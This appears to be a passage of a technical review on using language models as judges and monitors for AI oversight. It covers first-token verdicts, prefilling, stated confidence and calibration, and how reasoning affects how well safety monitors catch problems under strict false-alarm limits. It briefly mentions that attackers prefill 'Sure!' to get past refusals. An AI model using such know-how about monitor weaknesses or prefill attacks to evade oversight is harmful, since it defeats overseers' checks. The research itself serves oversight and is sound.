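A reply that starts with a verdict token may still end with the opposite verdict. Villuri and colleagues took 300 compliant pairs per judge and compared the first token with the conclusion of the full reply, where they could extract one. The two disagreed on 5.5% of pairs for Qwen3 4B, 5.4% for Phi-3.5-mini, 2.8% for Qwen3 8B and none for Llama. In a typical disagreement, the judge opens with "X", discusses both responses and concludes that Y is better.

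A compliance check can't detect these contradictions. Phi-3.5-mini led with a verdict on 97.1% of pairs, yet had nearly the highest contradiction rate. The comparison also doesn't show which of the two verdicts is correct more often. That depends on whether the written reasoning helps.

In other replies, the first token is a valid letter but not an answer. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling*, give the example "A possible answer could be C", which a first-token reading records as A. They suggest checking how much the tokens after the letter vary. A model that is answering tends to stop after the letter or continue in a fixed way, such as with a period, so many different second tokens suggest that the letter is often part of a sentence.

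### Remedies and their limits

The easiest precaution is to measure compliance using the same judge, prompt and task that the overseer will use. This requires no labels or generated text. Figures from other setups are of little use. Llama 3.1 8B began with a verdict on 99.8% of pairs in Villuri and colleagues' study, but with a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions in Cappelletti and colleagues' study, which used a different prompt.

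If compliance is low, the overseer can write the start of the judge's reply, as in the earlier "Rating A:" example. This is called *prefilling*, and attackers use it to get past refusals by starting a model's reply with "Sure!". Cappelletti and colleagues tried it on eight open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows some of their results, measured by how often the most likely first token was a valid option letter.

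| Model | Test | Without prefilling | With prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 9.5% | 99.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | MMLU | 0% | 99.2% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | MMLU | 27.6% | 61.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | MMLU | 10.7% | 41.2% |
| Ministral 8B | Social IQa | 94.3% | 71.5% |

Gemma's result was zero because it started every reply with "The". Prefilling also improved the choice among the letters. Llama's accuracy on MMLU, counting only the probabilities of the four options, rose from 63.1% to 68.4%, and its calibration improved. Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt was less reliable than prefilling and sometimes lowered accuracy.

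But prefilling doesn't always produce a letter, and it can even make one less likely, as the last three rows of the table show. The overseer should therefore measure compliance again after prefilling. Small details of the added text matter too. In *Mind the Gap*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and von der Wense (2025) found accuracy differences of up to 11% that depended only on how the space after "Answer:" was split into tokens. And on two tests that require more reasoning, Cappelletti and colleagues found that prefilled readings could still be less accurate than written answers.

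Prefilling also makes the judge commit to an answer when it might otherwise have worked through the problem or declined. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, found that an instruction to reply with only a letter also makes refusals much rarer, so a high compliance rate under such a prompt doesn't establish that the model would have answered if it had been free to decline. Villuri and colleagues consider prefilling a plausible remedy for judges but didn't test it, and Cappelletti and colleagues tested only multiple-choice questions.

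Another option is to read the first token and let the judge write a full reply only when that token isn't a verdict. Villuri and colleagues needed written replies for 1,678 of 11,596 presentations across their ten conditions, 85.5% fewer than generating every time. For the least compliant judge, the reduction was 58.9%. The result still differs from full generation when a judge opens with one letter and concludes with the other, so an overseer should also check a sample of the compliant replies. This method also produces a mixture of probabilities and plain verdicts, which is enough for counting wins or flips but doesn't put all the outputs on one scale for ranking.

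Written verdicts need checking too. When Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, asked for verdicts in free text, about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies had no verdict that the software could extract. Ayyagari then enforced a structured format. Such a format can put a reasoning field before the verdict field, as Xu (2026) did in *Cherry-pick Override*, so that the model isn't forced to answer at the first token.

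### Larger judges and models that always reason

We don't know how often frontier judges would begin their answers with a verdict. Villuri and colleagues tested none because, they said, the interfaces to frontier models don't expose logits. That is true of many of these interfaces, but not all.

Xu's results with a larger open judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, suggest that size alone doesn't remove the difficulty. The judge labelled claims as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. Even when Xu required a single letter, the letter wasn't always the first token. When it was, the next most likely tokens were punctuation and word fragments, and each of the other three verdict letters had a probability below one in ten billion. Xu then measured the probability of the verdict in its field after the written reasoning. It was at least 0.99998 in all 279 replies, similar to the saturated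 values that Qi and colleagues reported.

Some models always reason before they answer, so their replies don't start with a verdict. *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small language models as judges, allowed ten tokens per reply in its quick-verdict setting, and these models used all ten on reasoning.

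## How good is the confidence a model states?

An overseer can ask a judge to state its confidence without having access to log-probabilities or working out which token will hold the verdict. Older models stated high confidence almost regardless of whether they were right, and researchers mostly advised using token probabilities instead. Newer models can do better, though usually only with suitable prompting or training.

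### Ways of asking

The simplest prompt asks the model for an answer and a confidence level together. Kim and Kang used one from *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) that asks for a guess and the probability, between 0 and 1, that the guess is right.

An overseer can also show the model a finished answer and ask for a confidence rating, either as a number or as a phrase. This format suits a model acting as a judge. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model a question, the answer options and its own earlier answer, then had it choose one of ten classes from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a tenth of the probability range.

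The overseer can also ask the model for several guesses with a probability for each, such as "Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.25, Melbourne 0.05" for the capital of Australia, and keep the probability of the top guess. For a yes/no verdict, the model gives a probability for yes and one for no.

Calibration also depends on when the overseer asks for the model's confidence. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) found that the confidence models stated after answering a question was consistently better calibrated than the confidence they stated before attempting it.

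### Overconfidence and round numbers

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, which are now obsolete, had high calibration errors, averaging more than 0.377. The confidence values they stated were nearly all multiples of five, mostly between 80 and 100. Xiong and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating how people write about confidence.

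Small recent models still rarely state low confidence, even when they are wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled answers to math problems from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Each model stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of its responses, and often stated high confidence in wrong answers. Across eight math tests, Qwen3 8B got 59% of its answers right and had a calibration error of 0.344.

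Clustering is the harder fault to fix, because rescaling cannot separate equal scores. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) had Qwen3 32B classify film-review sentences from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The model used only eight distinct confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences. The pattern was similar across four datasets and two models.

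To see what this costs, take 1,000 labels with these invented confidences:

| Stated confidence | Labels with this value | Labels at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 150 | 1,000 |
| 95 | 550 | 850 |
| 90 | 200 | 300 |
| 85 | 60 | 100 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 |

Suppose the overseer has time to review 500 labels. A threshold can select 300 or 850, but no number in between. The overseer has to pick the other 200 at random from the 550 labels at 95, because they all have the same score. A limit on false alarms causes the same problem. If flagging every label at 95 would exceed the limit, the threshold has to drop to 90, and every error among the labels at 95, the largest group, is missed.

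Ties can also change which method looks best in a benchmark. Merdjanovska and colleagues measured the area under a curve that plots the accuracy of the accepted answers against the share rejected. The curve has points only where a threshold exists, so the evaluator must choose how to connect them. A straight line credits the score with thresholds it doesn't offer, while a step holds accuracy constant until the next real threshold. This choice alone moved consistency sampling, which asks the same question repeatedly and counts how often the answers agree, from the best method to the worst. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend steps.

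### Reading the probabilities of the confidence digits

If log-probabilities are available, an overseer can break the ties by treating the stated number like a rating and averaging over its possible digits. Wang, Luo and colleagues did this for confidences written as decimals. They read the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." and normalized them. Each digit *d* stands for the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95:

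$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Suppose a model writes "0.95" as its confidence in each of two answers. For the first, it had put a probability of 0.9 on the digit 9 and 0.1 on the digit 8, which gives a weighted average of 0.94. For the second, it had put 0.7 on 9, 0.2 on 8 and 0.1 on 7, which gives 0.91. The average is higher for the first answer, even though the written numbers are equal.

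This score takes its scale from the model's stated number and its fine ordering from the token probabilities. In Merdjanovska and colleagues' tests, it had the best area under the stepped curve, 2.3 points above the plain stated number. It needs no extra calls to the model but, unlike the plain stated number, it requires log-probabilities.

### A better prompt for newer judges

Hsiao tried to improve models' stated confidence by changing only the prompt, using 18 models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and several open-weight developers. The models acted as judges on three datasets. In AggreFact, they judged whether a source supports a claim (2,700 items for ten models). SummEval has expert ratings of 1,700 summaries (16 models), and HelpSteer2 has crowd ratings of chatbot responses (800 items for nine models).

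In the baseline prompt, the judge answered "True" or "False" and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, using a written scale on which 95 or more means the answer is trivially obvious and 55 to 69 means reasonable counterarguments exist. Hsiao then added a warning and a debate. The warning begins "You have been consistently overconfident in past evaluations" and includes an instruction to look for reasons the judge might be wrong. In the debate, the judge argues for "True", argues for "False", and then decides, all within a single reply.

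The table shows how the two additions affect five of the ten judges on AggreFact. Accuracy here is balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on true items and its accuracy on false items.

| Judge | Accuracy, baseline | Accuracy, both additions | Calibration error, baseline | Calibration error, both additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 81.7% | 79.3% | 0.112 | 0.044 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.7% | 78.0% | 0.177 | 0.135 |
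| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 81.9% | 0.127 | 0.091 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.9% | 82.0% | 0.091 | 0.033 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 83.0% | 0.131 | 0.112 |

Calibration improved for all ten judges. The five judges released up to mid-2025 lost 1.8 points of accuracy on average, while the five newer ones gained 0.7.

Hsiao also tested the additions separately, and nearly all of the improvement in calibration came from the warning. The warning alone cut the calibration error by 0.045 for the older judges and 0.036 for the newer ones, while the debate alone changed the error by 0.002 or less. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, adding the debate to the warning raised the error by about 0.02, so an overseer who mainly wants calibrated numbers from these two models could leave the debate out.

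The debate helped keep the scores spread out. When Hsiao replaced it with ordinary free-form reasoning, which tends to build a case for one side, the scores bunched together more. But a wide spread isn't valuable in itself, since random numbers would also be widely spread. The warning also works only because these judges were overconfident, and it would make a well-calibrated judge worse.

### Stated confidence against G-Eval

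Hsiao compared stated confidence with *G-Eval*'s expected score on SummEval, using the four GPT models that return log-probabilities. The SummEval experts agreed well about whether a summary was faithful to its source (0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement), less about whether it was coherent (0.55), and least about whether it was relevant (0.40). For each method, Hsiao measured how steeply the rank correlation with the experts' ratings fell as the experts' own agreement fell.

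The expected score declined less on the subjective criteria for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, while stated confidence declined less for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A small decline could mean that a score is equally bad on every criterion, so the average correlation matters too. The average correlation for stated confidence rose steadily with each GPT release, while that for the expected score fluctuated.

The result is good evidence that the old advice to prefer log-probabilities is out of date for some judges, but there are several reasons not to generalize it:

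- Only one model family allowed the direct comparison, and it rests on three criteria from one dataset.
- The signal wasn't the only difference. The G-Eval prompt asked for a rating and had neither the warning nor the debate, so better prompting may explain part of the advantage. The cap of five listed tokens on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 may also have cut off part of the distribution.
- Hsiao compared stated confidence with an expected rating, not with the yes/no probability of the "True" or "False" verdict.
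- Each judge scored one output at a time in a single call. Hsiao left out pairwise comparisons, and tasks with checkable answers such as code and mathematics.
- Nobody was trying to fool the judge, and the judge had no reason to mislead.

Hsiao also didn't report recall at a low false positive rate.

### Is it just the token probability in words?

A model's stated confidence could be a rough verbal copy of its token probabilities, in which case it would add nothing to a logit readout. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked inside Gemma 3 27B for the source of the stated number. They showed the model a trivia question and its own short answer, then asked it to rate its confidence without reasoning first.

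Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that the model had already formed an assessment at the line break right after the answer. The later request for a rating couldn't have influenced it, because each token can draw only on the text before it. When they shifted the activations at the line break in a direction associated with high confidence, the model later stated a higher confidence. When they copied the activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer hadn't changed. The same kind of shift had no effect just before the answer, at the position that produces its first token.

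They also blocked the model from attending to particular tokens while it wrote the rating. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an unrelated token did. Blocking the line break changed up to 21%. So the model seems to retrieve a stored assessment instead of working one out when asked. Most ratings stayed the same even with the line break blocked, so other routes probably contribute too.

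This stored assessment captures more than the probability of the answer. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues conclude that stated confidence reflects a richer evaluation of the answer. However, stated confidence predicted correctness less well than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

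These comparisons use the probability a model assigns to the words of its answer. The model computes both a yes/no probability and a stated confidence after answering, so the two could well draw on the same stored assessment.

Some of what stated confidence adds may be a model's attachment to its own answer. Kumaran (2026) argues this directly in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*. Kim and Kang found a similar pattern when they had five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters rate answers supplied to them. On questions the models had got wrong, they gave their own wrong answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer, and about as much as the correct one.

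The ratings depended little on correctness, which is the more worrying result for a judge. The correct answer received only 0.056 more confidence on average than a plausible wrong one. It got the same rating in 46% of pairs and a lower one in 22%. Wording had a larger effect, as switching a correct answer from another accepted form to the dataset's reference form raised the stated confidence by 0.114. These are small models that didn't reason first, so a frontier judge may do much better.

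In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) found that a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 was overconfident when it answered and then rated itself. Its stated confidence became much more useful when they forced it to reason at length before answering. A separate model that saw only the reasoning arrived at very similar confidences, so in this setting the stated confidence mostly summarizes text that an overseer can read.

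### Do models act on their confidence?

A model's confidence number is more than a learned phrase if it influences the model's decisions. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested for this influence with 1,000 four-option factual questions. The models first had to answer every question, then saw the same questions with abstaining as a fifth option.

GPT-4o's raw option probabilities were far too extreme. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues divided the logits by 4.1, a factor they had fitted on 1,000 other questions, which reduced the calibration error to 0.046. With two options, this division changes probabilities of 98% and 2% to 72% and 28%.

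The rescaled probability from the first round best predicted whether GPT-4o would abstain in the second, far better than the question's difficulty did. The model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%. The researchers could change the activations in Gemma 3 27B, and shifting them from low towards high confidence cut abstentions from 66.5% to 7.0%. So confidence helps cause the decision to answer or abstain.

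Models still use their confidence inefficiently. When GPT-4o could abstain, it answered 43% of the questions and got 69.1% of those right, compared with 63.7% on the full set. Its rescaled probability separated correct from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, keeping the 43% of answers with the highest probabilities would give an accuracy of about 94%. An overseer who can read the probability should therefore set a threshold in code instead of relying on the model to abstain.

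Telling the model which threshold to use doesn't solve this. When Kumaran, Daw and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to abstain below a given confidence, it abstained far too often. At an instructed threshold of about 46%, it still abstained half the time when its rescaled confidence was 80%.

Stated confidence and rescaled probability were loosely related, with a correlation of 0.3 to 0.4. In all four models, stated confidence was worse than rescaled probability at separating correct from wrong answers. Yet each signal helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other, which again suggests that the stated number isn't a copy of the token probability. Because the two signals are loosely related, they may also be worth combining for oversight.

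### Why comparisons disagree

Published comparisons of stated and token confidence have reached opposite conclusions. *Just Ask for Calibration* found stated confidence better calibrated, but *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found token confidence better on less common questions. Kim and Kang show that how researchers measure token confidence can alone reverse the result.

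Besides the bare question and the original prompt already described, they tried two prompts in between. The table gives the average lead of stated confidence, for the same answers, across five models and four datasets:

| Text before the answer | AUROC of stated confidence minus AUROC of token score |
|---|---|
| The question, then "Answer:" in the user's message | +0.134 |
| The question, then "Answer:" at the start of the reply | +0.153 |
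| An instruction to give only a short guess | −0.019 |
| The prompt that asked for an answer and a confidence | −0.055 |

Moving the word "Answer:" made little difference, but changing the instruction could change which signal was better. The better signal differed between the bare question and the original prompt in 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, counting only differences too large to be due to chance.

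Calibration is even harder to compare, because the prompt changes the average token score, which was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Low scores look well calibrated on hard questions and high scores on easy ones, regardless of how well they predict which answers are correct. The grading rule also matters, because requiring an exact match with the reference answer lowers the measured accuracy, bringing it closer to the low token scores and further from the high stated confidence.

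These results apply mainly to free-text answers. When the models chose a letter from a list of options, changing the prompt shifted the AUROC comparison by only 0.043 on average and never reversed it. A yes/no verdict is also a choice between fixed options, so it is probably less sensitive to the prompt. An overseer should still set the threshold with the exact prompt the judge will use, because in Kim and Kang's experiments a calibration fitted under one prompt didn't carry over to another.

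### Training a model to state better confidence

A developer can also train the model to state more accurate numbers. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the stated confidence *c*. A correct answer earns 2*c* − *c*² and a wrong one earns −*c*². If the answer has a probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is

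$$p(2c - c^2) - (1-p)c^2 = 2pc - c^2$$

which is highest when *c* = *p*. The model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It also earns more by being right more often, because the highest expected reward is *p*².

On factual questions, this training cut the calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors that were strongly overconfident, which Guo and colleagues define as wrong answers with a stated confidence above 0.7, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. Judging by the activations, training seems to have mostly sharpened a distinction the model already represented and made the stated confidence follow it more closely.

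Wang, Luo and colleagues found that such training often leaves the clustering in place. They trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, whose reward is algebraically the same as the one above. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC did not rise. The model was mostly moving between a few confidence values it used often.

The cause is that reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model tries. Let π*ᵢ* be the probability that the model states value *i*, *uᵢ* the expected reward for that value and *J* the average expected reward over all values. The training signal on the logit of value *i* is

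$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Suppose the right confidence is 0.40, but the model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.40 in 1%. The signal in favor of 0.40 is then about 0.003. If the model stated each value half the time, the signal would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, gives the model practice with the whole range of confidence values before reinforcement learning starts. They sampled 50 responses to each math problem and replaced the confidence in each response with a target, the average of the model's success rate on that problem and the correctness of the response (1 or 0). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, a correct response gets 0.80 and a wrong one gets 0.30. They then fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of responses for each of 100 target values. The model learned the confidence from all the responses, but the reasoning only from correct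 ones.

| Training of Qwen3 8B | AUROC, math | Calibration error, math | AUROC, other subjects | Calibration error, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR only | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |

The combination was best in every column, and accuracy didn't fall. But all the training problems were math, and the benefit was smaller on the other tests, which mostly asked for facts or reading comprehension. On those tests, CalibSFT alone made the ranking worse than the untrained model's. A developer who checks only calibration would miss this, because the calibration error fell.

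The training also improved the score based on the probabilities of the confidence digits. With CalibSFT before RLCR, the score's AUROC rose from 0.836 to 0.877 on math and from 0.697 to 0.715 on the other subjects. Its AUROC on math was about 0.01 higher than that of the written number, both before and after training. This improvement in the digit-based score may not extend to a yes/no probability.

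Both training methods require an automatic check of whether each answer is correct. That is easy for a math problem with a known solution. For a question such as "Did you lie?", a developer can give the reward only when they already know the truth.

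## Does reasoning before the verdict improve the signal?

Reasoning usually makes a judge's verdicts more accurate, but it tends to make the probability the judge assigns to a verdict less informative. Whether an overseer should want reasoning therefore depends on whether they act on the verdict or the probability.

### The gain in accuracy

A judge that reasons in writing before its verdict can work out its own answer and compare it with the one under review, as in the multiplication example. It can also check code or a proof one step at a time, whereas a one-word verdict depends on what the model can compute before its first token.

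*To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) measured the gain on current models. The judges chose the better of two responses on JudgeBench and LLMBar and the best of four on RewardBench 2.

| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | JudgeBench | 84.4% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | LLMBar | 87.8% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | RewardBench 2 | 82.7% | 87.8% |
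| Qwen3.5 4B | JudgeBench | 65.6% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | LLMBar | 67.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | RewardBench 2 | 72.3% | 85.0% |

With reasoning, the small open model came close to GPT-5.6 without reasoning, but took a median of 117 seconds per judgment on a laptop.

Developers can also train a judge to reason. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on 22,000 pairs of responses, each with one response made to be worse. For chat prompts, a model produced the worse response by answering a distorted version of the instruction. For math problems, the worse response had a wrong final answer. The judge wrote out its reasoning and was rewarded if it then picked the better response. It learned to list criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck both responses.

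This training raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on JudgeBench from 48.6% to 60.0%. A pair counted as correct only if the judge was right with the two answers in both orders. A Llama of the same size trained to imitate the general reasoning of DeepSeek R1 scored 46.0%. On this benchmark, the gain came from training the model to judge, since reasoning at length wasn't enough.

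The type of task matters too. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning helped mostly in math and coding. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy, and in some of the failures it introduced irrelevant considerations. *SLMJury* found nearly the reverse. Of its 13 small judges, 8 were more accurate on math when they gave quick verdicts, and 8 did better on general tasks when they reasoned first. However, its math answers can often be checked by matching a number or a symbol. Reasoning probably helps most when the judge has to work out something it hasn't been given.

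Moderation often doesn't require reasoning before the verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a model trained to give its verdict directly matched the same model trained to reason first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) compared two guards for assistants that handle images. In screening the assistants' replies, a guard that didn't reason scored slightly higher than a larger one that did, 77.3 to 76.6 on F1 (a measure that combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct), and was about 150 times faster. In screening users' requests, the reasoning guard scored higher, 78.7 to 75.9.

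### What happens to the probability

Once a judge has written "so this answer is wrong", the verdict token mostly repeats that conclusion, and its probability goes close to 0 or 1 whether or not the argument was sound. Wang and colleagues found that rating distributions were narrower after explanations, which is a milder form of the same effect.

Suppose a judge is asked whether a function handles an empty list correctly. In one sample of its reasoning, the judge follows the loop, concludes that the function returns 0, and assigns "Yes" a probability of 0.99. In another, it finds a division by the length of the list and assigns "No" a probability of 0.99. An overseer who sees either sample alone would think the judge was almost certain. The uncertainty is in which line of reasoning the judge writes, and the verdict token's probability in a single sample doesn't measure that.

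Let *r* be a line of reasoning about an output *x*. The judge's overall probability of "Yes" averages over all the lines it might have written, which an overseer can estimate from *n* samples:

$$P(\text{yes} \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(\text{yes} \mid x, r) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{yes} \mid x, r_i)$$

The two samples give "Yes" probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, which average 0.50. If seven of ten samples ended in "Yes" with the same confidence, the average would be (7 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01) / 10, or about 0.70. Each sample requires a full run of reasoning.

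Averaging shows only how much the judge disagrees with itself, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time still averages 0.99. When Na resampled the larger guard's reasoning, only 2.5% of its verdicts on text and 7.8% of its verdicts on images changed, so its overseer would learn little from averaging. Whitehouse and colleagues found that a vote over 32 samples raised accuracy modestly on a large set of preference and correctness tests, from 69.6% to 70.4% for their larger judge and from 59.8% to 61.3% for the smaller one.

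This problem dates back to the beginning of training on AI feedback. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model compared pairs of responses to decide which was less harmful, and its probabilities for options (A) and (B) became training targets for a second model that scores responses. These probabilities worked much better as targets than 0s and 1s when the model answered without reasoning. When it reasoned first, the probabilities were nearly 0 or 1, and graded targets would have required several samples per pair. The researchers instead *clamped* the probabilities, moving any value outside a set range to the nearest end of it. A range of 20% to 80% helped slightly, and 40% to 60% helped more. Without clamping, the final model learned to give more extreme responses.

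Under the reward-model loss described earlier, a target of 0.99 pulls the gap between two scores towards 4.6, while a target of 0.60 pulls it towards 0.41. Clamping therefore limits the harm from a confident mistake, but it doesn't restore the lost information, because a sound argument and an unsound one both end up at 0.60.

### When false alarms must be rare

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured how much the extreme probabilities hurt an overseer who can tolerate few false alarms. Their judges had to label users' requests or models' replies as safe or unsafe on nine test sets, and detect hallucinations (answers that a supplied text doesn't support) on six.

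They tested general models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters (QwQ, K2-Think and a distilled DeepSeek R1), and Llama models fine-tuned for each task. In both modes, they prefilled the verdict field and read the probabilities of the two permitted labels. In the reasoning mode, they did this after the model finished reasoning.

The table gives averages over the safety test sets, with recall at a 1% false positive rate.

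| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 76.9% | 80.6% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 80.0% | 77.7% | 31.8% | 29.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.6% | 78.9% | 33.5% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 79.4% | 81.9% | 32.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.5% | 81.8% | 36.1% | 24.1% |

Reasoning raised accuracy for four of the five models and lowered recall for all of them. The fine-tuned Llama model's recall fell from 40.0% to 13.8%, but a drop that large isn't typical. The same model lost only 2.3 points before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning raised its recall when it answered directly and roughly halved its recall when it reasoned first, so most of the gap comes from the training.

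At the usual threshold of 0.5, the fine-tuned model with reasoning catches 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flags 15.3% of safe ones. Its recall falls to 46.0% when the false positive rate is limited to 5%, and to 13.8% at a limit of 1%.

To see how confident mistakes arise, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and read the verdict probabilities. For one safe input, Llama 3 8B's probability of "unsafe" rose from 9% to 99%. The average over all false alarms rose in the same way. Some of that rise is to be expected, because they averaged only the inputs that the model had got wrong by the end. Overall, reasoning removed far more false alarms than it added. Without reasoning, Llama 3 8B wrongly flagged 1,095 safe inputs. Reasoning corrected 705 of them and introduced 63 new false alarms.

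Recall can still fall, because the remaining false alarms have scores near 1, where most of the correct alarms are. Take 1,000 safe and 1,000 unsafe texts, with a limit of 10 false alarms, and suppose the scores come out as follows:

| | Safe texts above 0.5 | Safe texts in the top group | Unsafe texts in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning (top group: above 0.8) | 150 | 10 | 400 |
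| With reasoning (top group: above 0.99) | 50 | 30 | 700 |

Without reasoning, a threshold of 0.8 catches 40% of the unsafe texts. With reasoning, the top-scoring group contains three times as many safe texts as the limit allows, so the overseer can flag only part of the group. If the order within the group is random, the overseer catches about a third of its 700 unsafe texts, or 23% of all unsafe texts, even though the judge makes only a third as many false alarms at a threshold of 0.5 as it does without reasoning.

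Reasoning can improve recall under a strict limit on false alarms if it leaves almost no false alarms at the ordinary threshold. On CovidQA, a hallucination test about medical texts, QwQ with reasoning flagged 2.4% of good answers at the ordinary threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, its recall was 70.6% with reasoning and 26.6% without.

### Stated confidence at the same limit

Chegini and colleagues also had QwQ output a confidence from 0 to 100 with its safety verdict and compared this number with the token probability from the same prompt.

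| Recall at a 1% false positive rate | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

Without reasoning, stated confidence caught nothing on five of the nine test sets. The two scores ranked texts similarly, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But the stated numbers are too coarse for a threshold that allows only 1% false alarms, which is the problem with ties described earlier.

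Reasoning nearly closed the gap between token probability and stated confidence, mainly by making the token probability worse. On three test sets, stated confidence with reasoning had higher recall than the token probability. The advantage of token probabilities in this test therefore came largely from reading them before any reasoning. The prompt also lacked the warning about overconfidence that helped Hsiao's judges.

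Current models may do better. In Subramanian's tests, the calibration error of GPT-5.6's stated probabilities was 0.075 without reasoning and 0.038 with it. Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning was the most accurate judge on all three benchmarks in the first table, but its calibration error was 0.087. Calibration error doesn't measure how much recall these models would keep at a 1% limit.

### Combining the two modes

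Averaging the judge's probabilities with and without reasoning recovers much of what each mode loses. On CovidQA, Chegini and colleagues got 79.2% recall from the average, higher than from either mode alone.

The reason is easiest to see if the reasoned probability *v* is always exactly 0 or 1. With *p* as the probability without reasoning, the combined score is

$$s = \frac{v + p}{2}$$

Every text with an unsafe verdict after reasoning scores at least 0.5, and every text with a safe verdict scores at most 0.5. Within each group, the quick probability *p* ranks the texts, which the reasoned probability does not. Two texts with *v* = 1 and *p* of 0.8 and 0.3 score 0.90 and 0.65, so the overseer can flag the first and not the second.

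The average isn't always best. For Qwen2.5 32B on the safety tests, it had a recall of 33.0%, compared with 36.1% for the quick probability alone, although it was slightly more accurate than either mode.

Prompting the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain also helped a little. On the ToxicChat test set, this raised QwQ's recall with reasoning from 21.5% to 40.1%. The mode without reasoning still did better across the test sets.

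### Looking for doubt in the written reasoning

If the verdict token carries little information after reasoning, the text before it may carry more. Qi and colleagues had judges list the claims in an output, check each against a source document and then give a verdict, all in one reply. Their score, VERDI, uses three measurements of that text:

- Step-verdict alignment is the share of intermediate conclusions that agree with the final verdict.
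- Claim-level margin is the share of claims on the majority side, so it is 1 when all the checks come out the same way.
- Evidence grounding is the share of the judge's quotations that actually appear in the source.

A small regression model combines these with simpler features, such as text length and the number of hedging words. It needs labelled examples to set the weights, but no further calls to the judge.

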